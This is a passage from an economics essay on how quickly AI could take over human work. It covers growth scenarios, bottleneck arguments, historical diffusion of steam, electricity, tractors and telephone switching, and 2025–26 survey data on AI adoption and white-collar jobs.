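Korinek and colleagues look at a much shorter period. They estimate that people did about 1.4% of all work with AI in mid-2026, which they calculate by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work on which people use it. Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios assume that this figure rises to 4%, 12% and 30% respectively by the start of 2030. They then model the effects on the US economy. The scenarios are not predictions and have no assigned probabilities.

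| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI (assumed) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

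Cognitive jobs here are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. If the ratio of cognitive work done with AI to that done without it kept growing at its average pace in each scenario, the share done with AI would take 14 years to rise from 10% to 90% in the modest scenario, 6.6 years in the substantial one and 4.2 years in the extreme one. This share includes work in which AI only helps a person, so full replacement would take longer.

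The wage rows show the effect of a bottleneck. In the extreme scenario, builders and electricians earn a third more than they would have without AI, because the economy needs more of their work and displaced office workers are slow to enter those trades.

Labour's share of income shows how much bottlenecks matter over a few years. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over 27% of tasks and helps a worker with another 3%. If every task kept its share of income, labour's share would fall from 60% to 44%. But tasks are complements, so the ones people keep become more valuable. By the paper's formula, labour's share would fall only to 49% if firms could get as much capital as they wanted at today's returns. Capital becomes scarce, however, so its owners earn more and labour's share ends up at 45%. The gap between AI's share of tasks and its share of value is small here because AI cuts the cost of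 a task by only 55%. The lopsided economy of the worked example would require far larger cost reductions.

Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, and in their scenarios AI's help with research adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas. Both make the scenarios slower than they might otherwise be, and the omission of robotics advances is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030.

### Whether double-digit growth is likely

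In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They suggest asking how rich a country will be before asking how fast it will grow. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% a year would make the country ten times as rich over the same period. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

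In their view, double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- fast automation throughout the economy;
- continued high spending on whatever AI automates;
- enough buyers for the output and enough investment to produce it;
- no cyber incidents that destroy economic value;
- much faster technological progress because AI does the research.

The second requirement is Baumol's problem from the buyer's side. If software gets cheaper and people spend the savings on care from human nurses or on houses with a sea view, growth depends on the supply of nurses and coastal land.

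Moll and Imas do not prove that all five are necessary. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% with very little contribution from faster research, although the scenario assumes the rapid automation that they doubt. Only the first is directly about replacing workers. AI could still take over most tasks if the other four all failed. Growth would then be disappointing, but the transition, measured by number of tasks, would take no longer.

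Even with a limit, output can grow very fast for a while. In the worked example, output can rise at most 100-fold, but a rise of that size over 30 years would mean average growth of 17% a year. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Under the simple formula with an elasticity of 0.5, output would double if AI did 30% of tasks for free and workers moved to the rest. If that happened over four years, growth would be almost 20% a year. In Epoch AI's model, growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate roughly 50–70% of tasks.

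### Getting past the bottlenecks

A bottleneck also creates a reward for removing it. In the example with ten tasks, someone who does the last human task earns about 100 times as much as before, whether or not the other workers move to that task. A machine that could do the task for 50 times the old wage would have been too expensive before, but now it would halve the cost. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their model. As wages rise, worse and worse machines become worth using, and people keep only the tasks that machines cannot do at any price.

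Slow forecasts depend heavily on whether some tasks limit the output of all the others, and for how long. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology rather than economics. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than in Jones's fastest case, and mostly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

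Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human tasks include comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Rewiring is a robotics problem. The other two could stay with human workers because people want a human to do them, and no improvement in AI would change that. But human workers would keep most of the income only if most spending went to such tasks, which are a small part of what anyone buys today.

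Firms can also reorganise work so that the bottleneck task disappears. Lifts stopped needing operators, for example, when manufacturers put the buttons where passengers could press them. Reorganising a whole firm is harder because its tasks depend on one another. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Imas and several co-authors argue that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it becomes competent at single tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. In one of their scenarios, AI takes on all the nonphysical work in research, and output in computer science and statistics grows 15-fold. In other scenarios, output in some fields only doubles. A model with a fixed list of tasks and a single elasticity hides such differences, and it probably overstates how long bottlenecks last in work that firms can easily redesign.

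### Slow growth with fast replacement

Real GDP growth, meaning growth after inflation, is an average of the growth in different goods and services, weighted by what people spend on each. As a product becomes nearly free, its weight shrinks, and further improvements to it add little to GDP growth. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude without much change in real GDP growth.

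Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over nearly half of all tasks in the United States since 1950, while the economy grew at an unremarkable pace. In one of their simulated futures, machines eventually do 97% of tasks and the other 3% always need people. Growth in income per person finally settles at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those last tasks. That is slower than today's growth, so GDP would be a poor guide to how much work machines had taken over.

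Weak links may also slow the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones points out that production requires every link in the chain, while breaking one link is enough to cause great damage. If an AI were superhuman only at software engineering, the tasks that people do would still limit most of the economy, but a criminal could use the AI to hack the financial system.

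## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Most people who expect the shift to take decades are probably thinking of history, though bottlenecks are a theoretical reason to expect the same. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories, and inventors took about a century to put them in ships and locomotives. Two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses because steam engines were too heavy for the soil.

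For a time, steam increased the demand for horses, because railways carried goods between cities but people needed horses to get the goods to and from the station. An agricultural census of 1860 noted how quickly the number of horses was growing. Steam began to substitute for horses only much later.

### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, find an average of 41 years for 31 technologies.

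| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Tractor | 1892 | 65 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

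The average lag fell from 58 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 17 years for later ones, if every technology that Fink and colleagues studied counts equally. Part of this drop is an artefact, because their data end in 2023 and the longest lag that could be observed for 4G by then was 14 years. But the data on personal computers cover several decades, and their average lag is still only 14 years. Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend towards faster spread.

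These figures measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, although they are often quoted as if they showed how long it takes to transform an economy. They are a better guide to when a transition starts than to how long it lasts. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model soon after its release, so the arrival lag for AI is close to zero in much of the world.

When a technology arrives and how heavily people then use it are separate questions. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that developing countries use the average technology they studied about half as intensively as rich ones, and that adoption does not follow the usual S-curve once they account for intensity. To learn how long a shift takes, we need cases in which somebody recorded how much of the work the new technology was doing.

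### Factory electrification, step by step

The best-documented case is the switch from steam to electric power in American factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous as a parallel to the computer. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the old system, in which one large steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

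Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883. Owners usually put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement was often cheaper than steam in small plants, but large steam engines were efficient enough to compete.

In the 1890s, some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs, too little for most owners to scrap a working plant.

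The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand in rows beneath a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work. Manufacturers reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to use unit drive eventually. Yet engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

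Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919. On an S-curve fitted through the 1899 and 1929 figures, the share takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Learning how to use electricity in factories took up roughly the first two decades. Engineers first saw it as a way to bring power to a factory, and only later as a way to distribute power inside. Devine quotes a motor company's engineer who recalled that customers bought motors to save coal and then discovered other savings that nobody had promised.

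The better design was widely known by 1904, but it still took more than twenty years to become standard. David and Wright blame most of the slow adoption before the 1920s on old plants that still worked well enough to be worth keeping. If plants last 30 years and owners replace an equal number every year, a new technology's share takes 24 years to rise from 10% to 90%, even if every new plant uses it.

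Other conditions had to change. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced the small generators in individual factories. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Managers began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, partly because one unreliable person could disrupt an electrified production line. An investment boom then paid for new buildings.

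Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electric motors already supplied half of the power by 1919, so electricity was replacing steam well before the economic benefit appeared.

### Tractors, telephone operators and computers

In January 1920, only one American farm in 28 had a tractor, according to census figures in Commercial Motor. By 1954, mechanical power had nearly displaced animals, according to the US Department of Agriculture (cited in Southeast AgNet, 2026).

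Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, reproduce the tractor's slow spread with a model in which farmers face no obstacles and choose whatever is most profitable, so those decades of delay need not have come from caution. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more human labour, became too expensive only when wages rose. Stokey (2018) dates the sharp rise in wages to the 1940s. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, treat the tractor as a replacement for animals that farmers already owned, and conclude that the shift was much faster than people generally think. If these studies are right, the tractor's history mostly shows how long a machine can take to become worth buying. AI is improving much faster than tractors did.

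Telephone switching is a closer parallel to AI, because a machine took over a task that people did with their heads and hands. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but in 1910 only about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers had automatic service, according to the Richmond Fed. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace its spread at AT&T, which ran most of the network. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, and dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930, 60% by 1940 and 100% in 1978. The pace between 1930 and 1940 implies a 10-to-90 span of 38 years.

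AT&T had capital, skilled managers and its own equipment factory, and operators were more than half of its workforce, so it had the means and a strong reason to automate quickly. But besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing, looked up numbers and handled emergencies. Replacing operators required new handsets, directories and accounting, as well as approval from regulators, and millions of customers had to learn to dial. Telephone numbers also began with the name of an exchange, which customers could not dial until letters were printed beside the digits.

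Even after AT&T had solved these problems, automatic switching was worth installing only where there were many subscribers. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of users, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion connections. Operators in big cities struggled with this complexity, but village exchanges gained little from automation. Each exchange could change over at a single moment, as the last one did at midnight on 4 June 1978, but the network took nearly sixty years because exchanges changed over at different times.

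Some technologies have spread much faster. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid maize, which farmers adopted quickly wherever it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics, which required no significant change in medical practice. They argue that machines replace people easily in self-contained tasks but slowly in tasks tied to many others.

Computers fit the slower pattern. In 1989, David's *Computer and Dynamo* compared them with electric power to explain why rapid innovation had done so little for productivity. Ten years later, David and Wright saw signs that faster growth was coming.

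### The argument from history

The usual argument from these cases is that an invention first works in a few favourable places, as the steam engine did at coal mines. People then have to make it cheaper and more reliable, adapt it to other uses and rebuild whole systems around it. AI is already good at writing code but less dependable where mistakes have serious consequences. On this view, AI has entered the same process, which has always taken decades or longer.

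The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this argument into a theory, which they call "AI as normal technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the name does not mean that AI is unimportant. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk given in July 2026, Narayanan divides the process into four stages:

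- researchers improve the methods;
- companies turn them into products;
- early adopters learn how to use the products;
- organisations, professions and laws adapt.

Narayanan says the last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, an early adopter of AI. He estimates that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. AI has sped up that part, but people still decide what to build and must understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it. He compares companies that want AI to be a "drop-in replacement" for workers with factory owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. He says it took 40 years to work out the factory layout that made electricity worthwhile.

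Another part of the theory is that AI can improve at many jobs only by doing them. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after three hours of practice against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years to develop. Waymo had to test every version of the cars on real roads. If other work resembles driving more than chess, each improvement in AI can come only after people have used the previous version.

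The comparison with electric motors has an important weakness. Devine estimates that driving machinery made up less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth. Replacing an engine with a motor could therefore save little, so owners had to redesign the factory to make the change worthwhile. Workers receive about half of the economy's output. An AI that cut labour costs by only a tenth, without any redesign, would save about as much as free power would have saved a factory in 1900.

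Large savings don't guarantee fast adoption. AT&T stood to save a great deal of labour by replacing its telephone operators, but it took decades to do so because so much else depended on them. The length of the transition to AI-dominated work may therefore depend less on how much firms could save than on how many jobs resemble an operator's in this respect, and on whether AI can take over the whole of such a job at once.

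*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. A gradual start can lead to a slow finish or a fast one, as the two-rate model showed. Narayanan accepts a version of this limit, since he applies the theory "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

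### AI as a newcomer instead of a tool

A prediction from history depends on the reference class, the set of past cases one compares AI with. New machines have taken decades to spread. But we could also compare AI with an educated, enterprising immigrant. Such a person can find out what needs doing, learn the local customs and become useful within months or a few years, without anyone having to redesign the economy first.

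Replacing a worker could be faster than giving one new tools. An artist may spend years learning to get the most out of a new drawing program, but a customer who used to commission pictures can switch to an image generator in an evening.

Today's AI only partly fits the description, because it can carry out well-defined projects but people still have to define most of them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also found it weak at open-ended work. Even real immigrants often spend years in jobs below their abilities while they learn the language or wait for someone to recognise their qualifications.

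The comparison with immigrants also concerns a single newcomer, while the transition would add a workforce larger than the existing one. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States, according to David and Wright, but that was only about 1% of the population. No country has absorbed newcomers who outnumbered its own workers nine to one within a few years, so we can't infer from the experience of immigrants whether an economy could find useful work for so many. The comparison does show that not everything that enters an economy takes decades to be absorbed, and it becomes more apt as AI needs less supervision.

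### Whether AI can install itself

In every earlier transition, people fitted the new technology into the economy. Steam engines could not design better steam engines, and motors could not plan a factory. A sufficiently capable AI, however, could study a firm, write the software that connects it to existing systems, test the result and train the staff. If installation takes a certain amount of skilled work, a large supply of cheap AI workers could finish it sooner.

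How much AI would help depends on how much of the delay comes from work that AI can speed up. Suppose a change would take 40 years at the old pace, and AI does part of the installation ten times as fast. The other parts still take as long as before, and none of the parts overlap.

| Part of the delay that AI speeds up tenfold | Total time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years |
| 50% | 22 years |
| 90% | 7.6 years |
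| 99% | 4.4 years |

AI can cut the time a technology takes to spread from decades to years only if it can speed up nearly all of the process. It could not have done so for factory electrification, because engineers knew by 1904 what to do, and owners then spent over twenty years wearing out old plants, waiting for cheaper power and finding the money to build. At AT&T, AI could have helped design the switches, the numbering plan and the new billing system, but it could not have rewired the exchanges without robots, and the change would still have had to wait for regulators and for customers to change their habits.

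Office work today is easier to change. The equipment is mostly software, and AI runs in data centres, so a firm does not have to wait for a building to wear out. More of the delay comes from planning, programming and training, which AI might do. Getting approval, building trust and settling legal responsibility would still take time.

AI also can't install itself until late in the transition, because reorganising a firm takes more capability than drafting its letters. The transition would therefore start at the usual human pace and speed up later.

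### The pace of human lifetimes

Christiano told Filan that the world once took hundreds of years to change a lot and now takes roughly 20 to 50. People take about that long to adapt, or to raise and train a new generation. Since people carry out the changes, it may be very hard for the world to change much faster than they do. If AI systems did most of the work, this limit would no longer apply, and Christiano expected large changes to take a couple of years and later a couple of months.

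The explanation fits motors and telephone switches, whose 10-to-90 spans of 31 and 38 years are about the length of a working life. It fits other cases less well. Steam took far longer than a lifetime. Personal computers and the internet reached the average country in 14 and 6 years, so people can take up something new well within a career. And factories took about thirty years to switch to motors partly because their existing buildings and machines lasted that long.

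Human lifetimes are therefore probably one of several causes of slow change, and the others would remain even if that one were removed. People would also still be involved as customers, voters and judges even if AI did most of the work. A patient who wants a human doctor may keep that preference for life, so change in some services could still have to wait for a new generation after almost everything else was automated.

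### Why the intuition is so strong

Many people feel sure the shift will take decades without having studied any of these cases, partly because of personal experience. *Lab vs. Life* describes living through the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, which all came with grand claims and then changed the world at an ordinary pace. Such memories are evidence, but they largely overlap with the statistics on diffusion, so someone who already relies on the historical record should not count them again. They also share the record's main weakness, which is that people did all the adapting.

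Several earlier alarms about automation were false. In 1940, participants in a congressional hearing expected telephone service to be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in a few years, but it took 38 years. Hamilton's *Continuous Path* (1997) describes another round of alarm in the mid-1950s. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* gives more recent examples. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct in five years, but their number has grown. AI has been close to human level in translation for almost a decade, yet employment among translators has been roughly stable.

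This record is good evidence against inferring that a job will soon disappear because a machine can do its central task. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do all the tasks in a job, because no earlier alarm involved such a machine. False alarms also do not show that the event will never happen. The 1940 prediction, for example, was right about the outcome but badly wrong about the date. After three false alarms, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, for use when nothing else is known, gives the next alarm a one in five chance of being right.

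Projects also often run late, because planners tend to imagine the steps going well and leave out the ones they have not thought of. This is a reason to distrust a firm that promises to automate its offices by next year. But a typical overrun would not stretch the transition to decades. A three-year transition that took three times as long would still take only nine years, and reaching thirty would require a tenfold overrun, as in the telephone forecast. The pattern applies less clearly to AI's abilities, which have improved faster than Cotra and the AI Futures Project recently forecast.

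The last reason, that "decades" sounds moderate, is not evidence. A cautious person can say "decades" without embarrassment because it falls between the views of people who expect an upheaval within months and people who expect little to change. But the middle of a range of opinions moves when the opinions do. According to *Lab vs. Life*, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, most people would have thought it quite fast for AI to emerge over decades.

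## How fast AI is being put to work, and what holds it back

Researchers have surveyed AI use at work for about three years, long enough to compare AI's spread with that of the motor and the telephone. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys that put US adoption at the end of 2025 at 18%, 41% and 78%. The 18% is a share of firms and the 41% a share of workers. The 78%, as TechInformed explains, is the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI, so large firms count for far more in it than small ones.

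A firm can count as an adopter if just one employee occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot, so none of these figures measures how much of the work AI does or whether anyone's job has changed.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The largest survey of firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, described in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The Bureau sends the questionnaire to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business in the panel of 1.2 million answers once every twelve weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

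The Bureau then began to ask about "any of its business functions", and this new wording made the share jump to about 18%, so the two series are not comparable. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison's averages for October 2026 are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for firms with one to four. Later figures may be harder to interpret, because an executive order has led the Bureau to call AI "Super Intelligence" in its questions.

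The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed American adults who had used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The figures come from the most detailed survey of workers, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Every quarter they question about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 and weight the answers to match the working population.

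Two other surveys support these figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Of those users, 30% had not used it in the past week and 24% had used it every day, so about 39% of all workers had used AI in the past week and 13% used it daily. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and also found that 13% used AI daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. Half used AI at work at least occasionally, up from 21% in mid-2023.

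### How much of the work AI does

Workers used generative AI for 4.1% of their hours at the start of the Bick, Blandin and Deming series and 6.3% by mid-2026. They estimated that it saved them 1.6% of all working hours at the start and 2.2% by mid-2026. These guesses imply that AI saves workers about 20 minutes for each hour they work with it.

Roughly three quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users, and only a quarter from people using AI more. People who had used AI in the past week had its help for about a seventh of their working time in 2024 and about a sixth in 2026. Senior managers use it for less time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

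For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those involved generative AI. They describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but there is no task for which more than 70% of the people who do it use AI. Two people doing the same task in the same occupation often differ in whether they use AI.

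Getting help from AI is also different from delegating work to it. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, found that a fifth of them delegated work to AI. Epoch AI warns that even delegation replaces people in some tasks, but not necessarily in whole jobs.

The table gives the 10-to-90 span for each measure if the ratio of use to non-use keeps growing at its recent pace.

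| Measure | Observed change | 10-to-90 span at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| US firms with 250 or more employees that use AI | about 30% to 41% in 8 months | 6 years |
| All US firms that use AI | 17.3% to 24.6% in 11 months | 9 years |
| Workers who use AI at work (Gallup) | 21% to 50% in about 32 months | 9 years |
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% to 39.2% in 21 months | 16 years |
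| Working hours with AI's help | 4.1% to 6.3% in 21 months | 17 years |

Measures that come closer to the amount of work AI does give longer spans. On the freelance projects and OpenAI research tasks described earlier, AI's success rates were rising at a rate that implies a span of 1.4 to 2.4 years. AI-assisted hours have grown more slowly, and their span is seven to twelve times as long. Work that AI does alone might have a different span, but nobody has published a comparable series for it.

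These spans are sensitive to small changes in the shares because the shares themselves are small. If workers had used AI for 3.6% of their hours in 2024 instead of 4.1%, the last span would be 13 years. Results for single occupations are even less reliable. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), scientists' assisted hours rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in a year, which would give a span of about four years. But the figure had been 12.7% one quarter earlier, which suggests that much of the movement is noise.

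The figures also mostly describe people using chatbots. Agents that can finish half a day's work without help are too new to have had much effect on surveys of ordinary workers. If these agents become widely used, assisted hours could start to grow much faster.

AI companies have also published usage data from millions of conversations. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with the data on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and found that the four sources differ on which tasks people use AI for, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two. The main problem is that a program sorting conversations has the text but usually not the user's occupation. It classifies more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. For example, a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist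 polishing a paper would both be counted as editing documents. The company data are therefore good evidence of what people ask AI to do, but they don't reliably show whose work it is changing, and they leave out people who don't use it.

### Software

AI's ability and its use have both advanced fastest in programming. According to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have automated almost all of their coding. Other technology firms seem to be well behind. In a Gallup poll described in North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026), about six in ten technology workers used AI frequently and three in ten used it daily, with hints that growth was levelling off. Many people in the sector don't write code, but daily use would probably still be higher than three in ten if AI wrote nearly all the code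 everywhere.

Narayanan estimates that coding is about a third of a programmer's job. If AI did all the coding at no cost, each programmer could finish one and a half times as much work. Employers would need a third fewer programmers to produce the same amount of software, and the same number to produce 50% more. Completely automating coding could therefore leave employment almost unchanged if demand for software grew enough.

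Beginners have fared much worse than experienced programmers. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (2026) reports that job postings for novice software developers fell 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers rose sharply. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and Girls Who Code, a charity that teaches programming. Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) found that entry-level hiring in technology had also fallen sharply in New York City.

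One would expect this if AI replaces the simple coding that firms used to give to novices and complements the judgement of people who can direct it. But a four-year comparison starts near the end of the pandemic hiring boom, when technology companies were hiring unusually large numbers of people, so some of the fall would have happened without AI. The end of the boom is a weaker explanation for the rise in senior pay, since a general slump should have hurt senior developers too.

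### Whether jobs are disappearing

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the American economy had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs.

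The size of the gap depends heavily on which earlier years count as normal. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used the faster growth of 2015–19 for a similar group of industries and got a gap twice as large. Neither calculation identifies a cause, and the November report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. Even if AI caused the whole 1.5 million gap, that would be only 4.5% of expected white-collar jobs, less than half of the 10% at which a 10-to-90 span begins.

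Comparing groups of workers gives better evidence about causes, because interest rates affect everyone to some extent. Tawil describes a Stanford study that compared occupations more and less exposed to AI. After ChatGPT appeared, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to the others, while older workers saw no such change. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* reports that Anthropic's researchers likewise found slower hiring of young people in some exposed roles but little effect on overall unemployment.

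According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work rather than AI, because novices are harder to train remotely. Yale's Budget Lab finds no clear effect of AI on the economy as a whole, though it regards the growing gap between younger and older graduates as consistent with one. Bick and colleagues note that several studies of this kind, including work by the Stanford group, measure an occupation's exposure to AI from chatbot conversations, in which a lawyer can be mistaken for an editor. Such errors usually blur the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs, so they cast more doubt on studies that find no effect than on studies that find one.

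Firms report almost no change from AI so far. The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the survey of November 2025 to February 2026, Tabarrok reports, 2.3% said it had raised employment, 2.0% said it had lowered it and 95.7% saw no change. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when half as many firms used AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. However, managers may not notice when AI leads a firm to hire fewer people, and the Census question covers only six months.

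Tawil sorts the participants in this debate partly by how fast they expect change. The "alarmed", such as Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, and they see the fall in junior hiring as an early sign. The "patient", such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades and can point to how little has happened after three years. The "excited" think AI will create more work for people than it removes, whatever the pace. Total employment data cannot yet show which pace is right, because while AI helps with only a few per cent of working hours, the effect on jobs should be small whether the transition takes five years or fifty.

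How jobs are lost affects the pace of the transition. Suppose firms stopped hiring altogether but laid nobody off. If a tenth of the remaining workers left each year, the workforce would take 21 years to shrink from 90% of its original size to 10%. If a fifth left each year, it would take ten. A transition of less than ten years would therefore also need mass layoffs, or new firms that take customers from the old ones. The surveys show little sign of either so far.

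### Why use lags behind ability

OpenAI tests its models on tasks designed by professionals, which come from 44 occupations and take an average of seven hours each. Tawil reports that in March 2026, expert judges rated a model's work as good as a professional's or better on 83% of a sample of 220 tasks. Around the same time, workers were using AI for about 6% of their working hours. AI's apparent suitability for an occupation also doesn't reliably predict how many people in that occupation use it. Bick and colleagues found that several published scores of AI exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations.

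The risk of errors is one thing that holds back the use of AI at work. Suppose AI can draft a report at almost no cost, but paying someone to check the draft costs $30. Skipping the check makes sense only if the chance of a serious error, multiplied by its cost, is below $30. The error rate must therefore be below 10% if an error costs $300, and below 0.03% if it costs $100,000. At the pace of improvement that Mertens and colleagues measured on ordinary work tasks, getting from 10% to 0.03% would take 18 to 23 years.

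That calculation probably overstates the delay. AI has improved faster on other tests, and human professionals rarely make so few errors, so an employer might accept an AI that errs no more often than they do. But the example shows why use can spread quickly in marketing and slowly in medicine even if AI is equally good at both. Liability widens the difference, since someone has to pay for mistakes and a firm may prefer to have a named professional approve the work. Bick and colleagues found low adoption in tasks that involve care or safety, and suggested responsibility and liability as possible reasons.

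Licensing rules limit the use of AI however capable it becomes. If the law requires a doctor's or lawyer's signature, only a change in the law can remove that requirement, and licence holders have an interest in opposing the change.

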